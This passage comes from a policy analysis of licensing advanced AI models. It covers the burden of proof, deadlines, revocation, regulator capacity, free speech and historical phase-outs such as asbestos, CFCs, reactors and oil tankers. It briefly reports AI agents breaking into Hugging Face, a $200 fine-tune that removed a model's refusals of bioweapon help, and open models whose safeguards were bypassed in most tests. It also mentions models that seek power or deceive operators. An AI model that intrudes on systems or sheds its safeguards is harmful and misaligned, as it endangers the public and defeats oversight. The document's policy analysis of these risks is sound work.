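The regulator must also decide how precisely to specify what an applicant has to show. A fixed rule might require a minimum score on a named test, while a principle might require only that the system be safe and secure, leaving the developer to argue in a safety case that it is.

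*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between rules and principles as a matter of degree. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when the regulator does not know which precautions work best, but they are less certain and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. It says this advice depends on several assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives differ from the public interest.

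In the United States, the time it takes to change a rule is another argument for principles, because a required test could be obsolete before it took effect. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the usual steps. The White House budget office may review a draft for up to 90 days, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. The total can reach 240 days, or 360 if a complicated rule needs a 180-day comment period, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from some of these steps.

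But decisions based on vague principles are harder to defend in court. American judges strike down agency decisions they find "arbitrary" or "capricious", so a regulator that rejects a safety case has to explain what was wrong with it. Salvador's scheme is a compromise in which the regulator writes specific requirements for each model while that model is in training.

### Deadlines, renewal and revocation

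The law must set out what happens if a regulator fails to decide in time. Salvador recounts that the US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse an unsafe medicine. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, and FDA reviewers now have six to ten months.

If a regulator's silence counts as approval, a short deadline puts the burden of proof back on the regulator, which must find the danger in time. A developer could then gain by submitting a long and confusing application. If silence counts as refusal, an agency with too few staff can bar a system by not reading the application. For the hypothetical system that brings $4 billion a year, a six-month delay costs society $2 billion in benefits. It also avoids $2.5 billion of expected harm if the yearly chance of the $500 billion disaster is 1%, but only $250 million if the chance is 0.1%.

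As a compromise, regulators could let a developer whose deadline has passed release the model to a limited number of users under supervision, much like the trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommended. This approach would not work for models released with open weights.

The burden of proof can also shift after approval. The regulator must find grounds to revoke a licence that has no end date, but if the licence expires after a year, the owner must show again that the system is safe. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment about every three months, and before any large update, because users and new techniques can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

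Revoking a licence is useful only if the owner can withdraw the system. Anderljung and colleagues say developers should be able to do this at short notice, and should avoid uses in which a sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous. Running a hospital's intensive care unit would be one such use. Miotti proposes regular drills in which a government contacts a company and has it take a product such as ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a licence entitles a developer to, and from when, because American companies can demand fair procedures before the government takes an entitlement away.

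### Do regulators know enough?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that the US government could run such a licensing scheme. They found no agency well placed or well resourced enough to audit AI systems, and no technical consensus on how to measure qualities such as fairness. They warn that rules become "window dressing" when nobody can follow or enforce them.

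Guha and colleagues also think regulators may regulate the wrong thing. After advances in synthetic biology in 2010, some people predicted that amateurs would build deadly viruses at home, but this did not happen. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had helped them plan a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If the information is already available, licensing chatbots may do less good than controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials.

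That comparison applies to models of 2023 that mostly answered questions. Unlike an encyclopedia, agents such as those that broke into Hugging Face take actions. A regulator should still ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already do. Anderljung and colleagues would also define dangerous abilities this way.

Supporters of licensing argue that regulators can manage despite the shortage of skill, because the owner has to produce the evidence and the regulator need not discover every danger itself. Schuett and colleagues assume that officials are better at judging a company's precautions than at writing detailed rules for them. Salvador adds that a threshold based on computing power would leave only a few models to examine. Examining them also looks affordable, since twenty inquiries a year like METR's into the Hugging Face breach would use about $8 million worth of access to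 models.

Skilled staff are harder to find. An agency that cannot recognise a bad safety case will either refuse every application or approve any that a company presents confidently. Anderljung and colleagues accept that a gap in knowledge can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Their suggested remedies include using independent experts, rotating officials between jobs, and making former officials wait before they work for a regulated company. These measures make capture less likely but do not supply the missing expertise, so a government would have to start hiring well before it began to refuse licences.

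### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Guha and colleagues also warn that some regulation could help powerful AI companies by reducing competition. Preparing an application costs roughly the same whatever the size of the applicant. If the evidence for one model cost $30 million, it would add 3% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but make a $5 million project seven times as expensive.

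A threshold would exempt smaller projects from licensing. According to Salvador, the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, and the trend pointed to $1 billion by 2027. Few companies that could afford such a training run would find the licence their main obstacle. Anderljung and colleagues also propose that governments subsidise smaller applicants.

This reply weakens as small models become more dangerous. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss models that can do serious harm. Lowering the threshold would impose licensing on the small firms it was meant to spare. The regulator then has to choose between protecting competition and covering more of the dangerous models, although shared, state-funded testing centres would ease this trade-off.

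### Can a test before release predict behaviour in use?

Approval before use suits products that stay the same. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain why AI agents change in use. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it, may recruit other agents, and changes its methods as it receives new information. Reed and colleagues borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" for shifts in an agent's behaviour as its interactions accumulate. A model that passed every test in March could be part of a system that behaves quite differently in June.

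Knowledge of the risks is also split among the company that trains the model, the one that adapts it for a particular business, and the one that uses it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user, who knows the task, may never learn of those weaknesses. Some dangers arise only from the combination of weakness and task, and licensing the developer alone would miss them.

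Certification still works for some autonomous systems. Reed and colleagues point out that regulators usually test self-driving vehicles before allowing them on the road, as a 2024 British law provides, and that each such scheme covers only one activity. For general-purpose agents, the objection is decisive against a certificate that the developer earns once and keeps, but much weaker against a licence that requires monitoring, accident reports and a fresh assessment after major changes. The regulator could also license companies that put agents to especially dangerous uses, even if they did not train the model.

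Continuing supervision has its own weakness. Reed and colleagues argue that checking afterwards does little to control systems that act without human approval, and that regulators must become more active. A licence might therefore have to require monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working. This condition would make monitoring, which OpenAI now pays for voluntarily, a required cost of operating.

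### Is publishing a model protected speech?

In the United States, a developer could argue that a model is a form of expression and that requiring permission to publish it violates the First Amendment. Courts are suspicious of any law that makes people get official approval before they speak. In cases including *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state film censorship board, they have allowed such laws only if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, the applicant can go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

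The last condition conflicts with the main purpose of licensing AI. If it applied, a regulator could not refuse a licence merely because the evidence was inconclusive.

Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive a free-speech challenge. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. An appeals court drew a similar line in a 1999 case about encryption software. Even if a court regarded a model as speech, it might treat rules that targeted the model's conduct, such as seeking power or deceiving its operators, as content-neutral. The government would then not need the special safeguards, and would only have to show that its rule was substantially related to an important interest.

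Rules against producing certain text, such as instructions for a biological weapon, would be harder to defend because the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher conclude that courts may accept restrictions based on future harm, though some judges may find loss of control of an AI system too abstract.

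Their conclusion is a prediction, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech or whether the First Amendment protects the output of language models, and the 1999 decision does not bind other courts. A cautious legislature could publish precise requirements, so that the regulator could justify refusing a licence by naming the requirement the developer had not met. That would make the burden of proof easier to defend, but it would push the regulator towards fixed rules, which go out of date fastest.

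### How AI companies have changed their position

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before release. Salvador lists Amodei of Anthropic among the other supporters of government approval that year, and Guha and colleagues cite a similar call from Microsoft. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

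After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI partly returned to the view that the developer should bear the burden of proof. Its training guidelines of September 2026 and its November proposal for common limits on capability both take this position. But under the guidelines, the company's own senior leaders judge the evidence, whereas under a licensing system someone with no stake in the product would decide.

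OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want common rules, since a licensing law would hold its rivals back too. That helps explain Ferguson's warning about "moat digging", though it does not make OpenAI's safety argument wrong. The industry remains divided, and Huang of Nvidia still opposes new rules.

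## What happened when earlier technologies could not meet their safety costs?

Governments have dealt before with owners who could not meet their safety costs. Four well-documented cases are asbestos in the United States, Japan's nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer, and single-hull oil tankers. The cases differ in who had to prove what, and in how long the dangerous product stayed in use.

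### Asbestos in the United States

Manufacturers put asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre, into insulation, cement, roofing and brake linings. People who breathe in the fibres may develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the linings of the chest and abdomen, often decades later. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) dates the scientific consensus on these dangers to the 1960s and cites estimates that past and present exposure kills more than 40,000 Americans a year.

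Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the maker of a new chemical had to submit it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for review before selling it. But tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale, including asbestos, could stay on the market unless the EPA showed that they posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency had to consider the economic consequences and choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection. The options ranged from warning labels to a total ban.

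The EPA chose asbestos as its test case, announcing its plans in 1979 and issuing a ban on almost all asbestos products ten years later. *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Nakayama, 1992) describes the ban's three stages: flooring, roofing felt, clothing and any new uses had to end by August 1990, brake linings and similar products by August 1993, and the remaining building materials by August 1996. The agency expected the ban to prevent 202 cancer cases by 2000 at a cost of about $450 million, or roughly $2.2 million per case. That was well within the $400,000 to $7 million at which its guidelines valued a life.

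Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges examined the ban product by product and found that for some products it cost far more per life saved than the average.

| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128m–$227m | 3 | $43m–$76m |
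| Shingles | $23m–$34m | 0.32 | $72m–$106m |
| Coatings | $46m–$181m | 3.33 | $14m–$54m |
| Paper products | $4m–$5m | 0.60 | $7m–$8m |

The court remarked that more than a dozen Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks in the same 13 years, about twice as many as the EPA's bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and coatings would save. Most of the expected benefit came from banning asbestos in brakes. The judges objected that the EPA had not dealt properly with a claim that asbestos-free brakes would cause more crashes. Rothschild thinks they gave that claim too much credit, because European cars already used such brakes.

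More broadly, the court faulted the EPA for comparing various bans only with taking no action on asbestos, without calculating how many lives a milder rule would save. It also faulted the agency for relying on benefits to the general public that it could have quantified but had not. The judges refused to let unquantified benefits serve as a "trump card" that could justify any cost.

Many environmentalists concluded that no ban could survive such a test. Rothschild, who studied the EPA's archives, argues that the agency could have passed it with better arithmetic. Much depended on discounting, the practice of reducing the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. If a life is worth $3.7 million, the figure she uses, then preventing a death 30 years from now is worth

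$3.7 million ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ $1.5 million

at a discount rate of 3% a year, but only about $210,000 at 10%. The White House budget office wanted 10%. For an early version of the ban, Rothschild calculates benefits of about $7.5 billion against costs of $5.8 billion at the lower rate, and $1.4 billion against $1.9 billion at the higher one. For the final version, the 202 prevented deaths come to about $330 million at 3%, which is less than the $450 million cost. She believes that counting deaths among the general public would have put the ban ahead.

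That last step is the weakest in her argument, because the available figures for the public came from the National Academy of Sciences, which warned in its report against treating them as definitive. Even a better total would not have answered the objection that some individual bans cost too much. Nakayama sided with the court and thought it was right to make the EPA count what society gives up when it stops using a material. Both writers agree that the EPA should have compared more options.

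The delay had weakened the EPA's case. While the agency and the White House argued, the workplace regulator OSHA tightened its limits and manufacturers stopped using asbestos in several major products. By the early 1980s Americans were using less than a third as much asbestos as in 1973. The number of cancer cases the ban would prevent fell from more than 2,000 in the early proposals to 202. Workers added to the pressure by filing more than 30,000 injury claims by the 1980s. But liability had limits, since the claims led Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, to file for bankruptcy in 1982.

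The EPA never reissued the asbestos ban. According to Rothschild, its staff were demoralised, its leaders preferred voluntary agreements, and companies were giving up asbestos faster than the agency could write rules. The agency did not try again to ban a chemical already on the market under the same power until Congress changed the law in 2016.

### The second asbestos ban

The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement. They also excluded cost from the evaluation of a chemical's risk (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, 2025). The EPA must still consider cost when it chooses how to restrict a chemical that has failed the evaluation. The law therefore moved from a single balancing test to two steps, somewhat like the two tiers of American nuclear law, although the second step still determines how strict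 the rule will be.

In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to prohibit the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still imported. The deadlines depend on how hard each use is to replace:

- Vehicle brakes, oilfield brake blocks and some gaskets had to go after about six months.
- Chemical plants had two years to replace most sheet gaskets. Makers of titanium dioxide and processors of nuclear material have five, and one government nuclear site has until the end of 2037.
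- Companies that make chlorine with asbestos filters had to stop importing asbestos at once, but have at least five years to convert their plants. An owner converting several plants may take up to 12.

Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, so closing the chlorine plants immediately could have endangered health in another way. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization complains that the allowance will expose workers to asbestos for years longer and that the rule does not protect mechanics who handle old parts (Rodgers, 2026, *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*). The group also wants Congress to ban the other five types of asbestos, which the rule does not cover.

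The rule has survived so far, but no court has upheld it. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider parts of the rule. It dropped that plan within a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). In May 2026 the chemical industry withdrew its challenge to the agency's risk estimate. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that it did so because the affected companies were already complying with a requirement, so winning the point would no longer have helped them. Campaigners took the withdrawal as an admission that the science was too strong to fight.

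On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all the challenges from industry, unions and health groups. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* explains that no challenger had supplied evidence in time that the rule harmed it or its members. The judges therefore did not consider whether the EPA had exceeded its powers.

Two months earlier, on 15 September, another panel of the same court had answered that question for a different chemical when it struck down the EPA's 2024 rule prohibiting 40 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent. The National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* reports the court's reasoning that the EPA must judge each use of a chemical separately, must take account of the protective equipment that workers wear, and may not treat "unreasonable risk" as meaning any risk above zero. Congress had excluded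 cost from the first step, deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, but the court still demanded strong evidence for each part of a ban. The EPA is now considering how the decision affects its rules on other solvents.

The United States took 45 years to go from its first notice to a ban on the last known uses, and some owners have until the mid-2030s to comply. The health effect of either ban is almost impossible to measure, because today's deaths mostly reflect exposure decades ago and consumption had fallen steeply before the second ban began.

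### Japanese reactors after Fukushima

After a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's parliament created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and allowed it to apply new standards to old plants. The July 2013 standards required owners to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis and to install more backup power and cooling. Owners had to show that a reactor met the standards before restarting it, and they could not get an exemption by arguing that the work was too expensive.

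Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. Their owners eventually retired 21 of them, including all ten at the two Fukushima plants. Most of the others they retired were small and approaching 40 years old, the age at which a reactor needs special permission to keep running. If an upgrade cost ¥100 billion (an invented figure) and the reactor then ran for 20 years at 80% of its capacity, the upgrade would add about ¥2 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour from a 350-megawatt reactor, but only about ¥0.9 for an 800-megawatt one. Kansai Electric's decisions at its Mihama plant broadly fit this arithmetic. It closed the two small reactors in 2015 and upgraded the larger third one, even though that reactor had opened in 1976.

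The regulator set the standard, but the owners decided which reactors to close, based on whether meeting it was worth the money. In 2015 the government made closing easier by changing the accounting rules so that a company could spread the loss over ten years and recover it from its customers.

Owners who chose to upgrade had longer to build one part of the protection, a separate control centre for use after a terrorist attack. The centre is meant to cool the reactor by remote control and prevent a massive release of radioactive material (The Japan Times, 2019). The NRA first set a deadline of July 2018 for every plant. In November 2015 it relaxed the deadline to five years after the approval of each plant's detailed design, which gave Kyushu Electric until March 2020 for the first reactor at its Sendai plant.

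Construction of the emergency facilities fell behind. In April 2019, the NRA announced that it would not let reactors run past their deadlines (The Japan Times, 2020). Kyushu Electric shut down Sendai 1 on 16 March 2020, the first time an owner had suspended a Japanese reactor for missing such a deadline (World Nuclear News, *Kyushu misses deadline for Sendai 1 emergency facilities*, 2020). It shut down the second reactor in May. The control centre for Sendai 1 was ready by 11 November. The reactor restarted that month, several weeks ahead of the company's plan (World Nuclear News, *Sendai 1 returns to operation with emergency control room*, 2020). The company had used the eight months to inspect and refuel the reactor, work that would have stopped it for part of that time anyway.

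Sendai 1 was no more dangerous the day after the deadline than the day before, which is a fair objection to shutting it down. The NRA had let it run for more than four years without the control centre, so it evidently thought the risk tolerable for a while. But an owner has little reason to hurry if it expects the regulator to extend every deadline, and the NRA had already extended this one. Refusing a second extension made the remaining deadlines believable, though not every owner met them. Kansai Electric had to shut down Mihama 3 in 2021 for missing the same kind of deadline. In 2025 Kyodo News reported that a shortage of construction workers would delay the restart of a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the country's largest nuclear plant, until 2029.

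The owner of Tsuruga 2, a Japanese nuclear reactor, could not solve its safety problem by spending more. Japanese rules forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault, defined as one that may have moved in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. A fault lies a few hundred metres from the reactor, and the owner, Japan Atomic Power, had to show that it was inactive or did not continue under the building. The company applied to restart the reactor in 2015, but the Nuclear Regulation Authority interrupted its review after finding that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples. On 13 November 2024 the regulator refused permission because the company had shown neither. This was its first refusal under the standards adopted after the Fukushima accident.

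The NRA did not have to prove that the fault was active, and under a law like the American asbestos law of 1989 the reactor might have kept running while the experts argued. But such caution may keep a safe reactor idle, because nobody can prove that a fault did not move 120,000 years ago. Japan Atomic Power said it would collect more evidence and apply again. The electricity companies that buy its power have continued to pay it fixed charges, which they can pass on to their customers.

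Owners had restarted 14 of the 33 remaining reactors by the end of 2024. None of the 14 has had a severe accident since restarting, but by the rule of three, that record is far too short to show that the standards work.

The harms of the long shutdown are easier to see. Japan's industry ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power with imported fuel cost an extra ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 financial year. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less because electricity prices rose, and that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Their estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from that of the government's energy-saving campaigns. Many reactors would also have stayed shut for a time whatever the safety rules, because local governments and the public opposed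 restarting them. Even so, critics say safety floors fail to account for forgone benefits like these.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because the chemicals were not flammable and did not poison the people who used them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Owners could not prevent this with better filters or more careful handling, because most of the gas eventually escaped, so the only effective measure was to stop making it.

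Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and before researchers had established that CFCs caused it. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their consumption by 1998. But it let members tighten the timetable for listed chemicals by a vote, without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. As the evidence grew, they voted for a complete phase-out by 2000, then brought the date forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

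The members allowed some production after those dates through essential-use exemptions. Under criteria that they adopted in 1992, a use qualified only if

- it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and
- no technically and economically feasible alternative was available that was acceptable for health and the environment.

Even then, a country could permit new production only after taking all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and only if existing or recycled stocks could not meet the need. A government had to nominate each use, a panel of technical experts examined the request, and the members jointly set a quantity for a limited period. Applicants therefore had to justify the use repeatedly, and could not do so by their own convenience or profit alone.

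Asthma inhalers were the main use exempted from the CFC phase-out, because patients needed them and companies took years to develop and test other propellants. The United States ended sales of the most common CFC inhaler at the end of 2008 and of the last ones at the end of 2013. The replacements were technically feasible but could be too expensive for some patients, because they were under patent and the cheap generics had used CFCs. Anupam Jena and colleagues found that privately insured Americans paid an average of $13.60 per prescription in 2004 and $25 just after the 2008 ban.

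Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and objected to paying for its repair. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals in poorer ones. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to work without CFCs, for example, the fund can cover the extra cost but not an expansion of the factory. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, which has approved more than $4 billion in spending. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to do so.

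World production of CFCs fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because some of the gases last a century in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The EPA estimated in the 1980s that the benefits of the phase-out to the United States would exceed the costs more than a hundredfold, mainly because of the cancers prevented, so by its figures the phase-out would have passed even an ordinary cost-benefit test.

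Some economists doubt that the Montreal Protocol deserves all the credit for the phase-out of CFCs. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions by more than the treaty then required, which suggests they would have made those early cuts anyway. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it had substitutes to sell. These doubts apply to the first few years, and they do not easily explain why developing countries, which had less to gain from acting alone, also finished on schedule.

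The phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol had flaws. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. The protocol's members had relied on countries' own production reports, and only independent measurements of the air revealed the cheating. Many of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to phase those down too.

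### Single-hull oil tankers

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between its oil and the sea. In a double-hull tanker, an empty space separates two layers, so a rock can tear open the outer one without reaching the oil. In March 1989 the single-hull *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. A double hull might have reduced the spill by more than half.

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. It required double hulls on newly ordered tankers and phased out the old ones by age and size. The reasoning was that an old ship has less remaining value to lose and a large one can spill more. In 1995, single-hull tankers of at least 30,000 gross tons, a measure of a ship's volume, had to leave American trade at the age of 28. The age limit fell by one year each year until it reached 23 in 2000, so a ship built in 1970 had to leave in 1997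 and one built in 1980 had to leave in 2003. In 2010 the law barred the remaining single-hull tankers, with exceptions for some small vessels and for ships unloading at a deep-water port or well offshore. Tankers with only a double bottom or double sides had until 2015.

Congress judged the single-hull design as a whole, so no official had to prove that a particular ship was dangerous, and an owner could not escape the rule by showing an excellent record. Such a rule is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check the ship's plans and date of construction. It can also shut out other solutions. The international rules of 1992 accepted alternatives that protected the sea equally well, such as a tanker with a deck halfway down that lets water pressure hold the oil in, but the American law did not.

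The international timetable was slower at first, and single-hull tankers kept operating outside American waters. The 24-year-old *Erika* broke up off France in 1999, and the 26-year-old *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, spilling about 63,000 tonnes of oil. After each disaster, governments brought the phase-out dates forward through the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. The oldest type of single-hull tanker had to stop operating by 2005 and most others by 2010, although the country where a ship was registered could allow some to continue until 2015. South Korea still admitted single-hull tankers in 2007, when a drifting crane barge punctured one, the *Hebei Spirit*, and about 10,000 tonnes of oil reached the Korean coast.

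Large oil spills from tankers have become much rarer. ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation, recorded an average of about 25 spills of more than 700 tonnes a year in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s, eight in the 1990s, three in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The largest drop came before the phase-out of single-hull tankers began. Navigation also improved, inspections became stricter and liability for spills rose over the same years, so these averages alone cannot show how much of the decline was due to double hulls.

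Comparing accidents gives better evidence. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin examined American accidents between 2001 and 2008 and found that double hulls reduced the average amount of oil spilled in an accident by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. It is less certain that this reduction was worth the money. Double-hull ships cost more to build and maintain, and Scott Brown and Ian Savage concluded in 1996 that the costs of the American rule would probably exceed its benefits. Under a strict cost-benefit test, regulators might have kept the old design and spent the money on tugs or pilots.

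The phase-out also moved some of the danger to ore shipping. Owners converted some large single-hull tankers to carry iron ore, which the oil tanker rules did not cover. One of them, the *Stellar Daisy*, suffered a catastrophic structural failure in the South Atlantic in 2017, and 22 of the 24 people on board died.

### Comparing the cases

The table treats the two American asbestos bans separately because the law changed between them.

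| Case | Who had to prove what | Was there a substitute? | Who paid? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1989 ban | The EPA had to prove that the risk was unreasonable and that no milder rule would do | For most uses, though industry disputed their safety | Victims and the companies they sued, since the ban failed | Ten years to write, two to lose in court |
| Asbestos, 2024 ban | The EPA had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, leaving cost aside until it chose the restrictions | Yes, but converting chlorine plants is slow | Manufacturers and their customers | Eight years from the new law, and up to 13 more for the last uses |
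| Japanese reactors | The owner had to prove that each reactor met the new standards | Imported coal, oil and gas, with their own harms | Owners, electricity customers and taxpayers | Immediate while shut; most remaining reactors were still idle after 11 years |
| CFCs | A country wanting an exemption had to prove that the use was essential | For some uses in 1987 and most by 1996 | Companies, consumers and, for poorer countries, the fund | About eight years in rich countries, 22 in poor ones |
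| Single-hull tankers | The owner had to show only that the ship had a double hull or was within its age limit | Yes | Shipowners and buyers of oil | 20 to 25 years |

In these cases, what happened while the evidence was in dispute depended largely on who had the burden of proof. Asbestos stayed on sale during decades of argument, while the Tsuruga 2 reactor in Japan stayed shut. The long delay over asbestos harmed workers and their families, and the one over Tsuruga 2 raised costs for electricity customers.

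Substitutes made a phase-out easier, but governments did not always need to wait for a perfect one. The Montreal Protocol set its first deadlines when companies had no good replacement for several uses, and the prospect of a guaranteed market encouraged them to develop one. Exemptions covered the uses that still had no replacement when the deadlines arrived. This approach worked because substitutes were feasible, whereas no research programme could have removed the geological fault at the Tsuruga nuclear plant.

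Under staged deadlines, the riskiest equipment may keep operating wherever the timetable is slowest, as the oil tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* did. Governments can reduce this problem by coordinating their deadlines, as they eventually did for tankers, and by checking where the old equipment goes.

These four cases cannot show how often barring a technology succeeds, because all four are famous, the dangers were real, and governments eventually acted. A fair sample would also include dangerous products that no government restricted and safe ones that a government nearly banned. In 1977, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, and scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind those tumours did not apply to people.

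Four cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. The CFC phase-out had falling prices for substitutes, a handful of large manufacturers, a fund, trade restrictions and benefits far greater than its costs. The 1989 asbestos ban faced a hostile budget office and a demanding statute, and the arithmetic behind it was poor. Any of these differences might explain why the phase-out succeeded and the ban failed.

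## Do those precedents carry over to AI?

Asbestos factories, CFC plants, reactors and oil tankers are large objects that inspectors can visit and owners can take out of service. An AI model is a computer file that people may use for thousands of purposes, and its owner may replace it within months. Some of these differences make a ban more attractive than it was for the older technologies, and others make it less likely to work.

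### Copies that nobody can recall

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology as well as its uses, partly because it differs from earlier inventions. Models develop abilities that nobody programmed into them, even their makers have a poor understanding of how they work, and they increasingly act on their own. They are also cheap to copy, whereas a tonne of asbestos can be used only once.

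People who copy a model can also remove its safeguards. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million, and which refused to help a user obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 on further training, after which the model gave step-by-step advice. (The recipe, Arbel and colleagues add, is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.)

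Developers of newer open models have not solved this problem. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models. But British and American government testers found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, an open model from Z.ai's Chinese rival Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not block the writing or use of attack code, The Decoder reports.

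According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, exclude them or withdraw the model. This strengthens the case for barring a model before publication and weakens the case for barring it afterwards. American officials who were slow to restrict asbestos could still hope to stop its production later, but a regulator that waits until a developer has published dangerous weights loses that chance.

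A late order would still have some effect on the largest models. K3's weights fill about 1.4 terabytes and need a server with several specialised chips, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Most users will probably rent access from cloud companies, which a regulator can order to stop. But criminals and foreign states could keep running their own copies.

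Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, argues against requiring developers to keep control of their models. A developer that must always be able to shut a system down can never publish it for others to build on. Howell compares such a requirement to holding an artist liable for every offensive work derived from the original, or a carmaker liable for a suicide bomber's use of a car. Open models also have advantages over hosted services. AISI notes that users can run them without sending data to the developer, and that no provider can change or withdraw them. In July, 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon, backed a letter asking Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on open models.

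Howell's argument is strong against a shutdown duty for every model, but weaker against a duty limited to the few models that would be most useful to attackers. A bomber can use a car only once, while thousands of attackers can use the same published model at the same time.

### How soon an open model catches up

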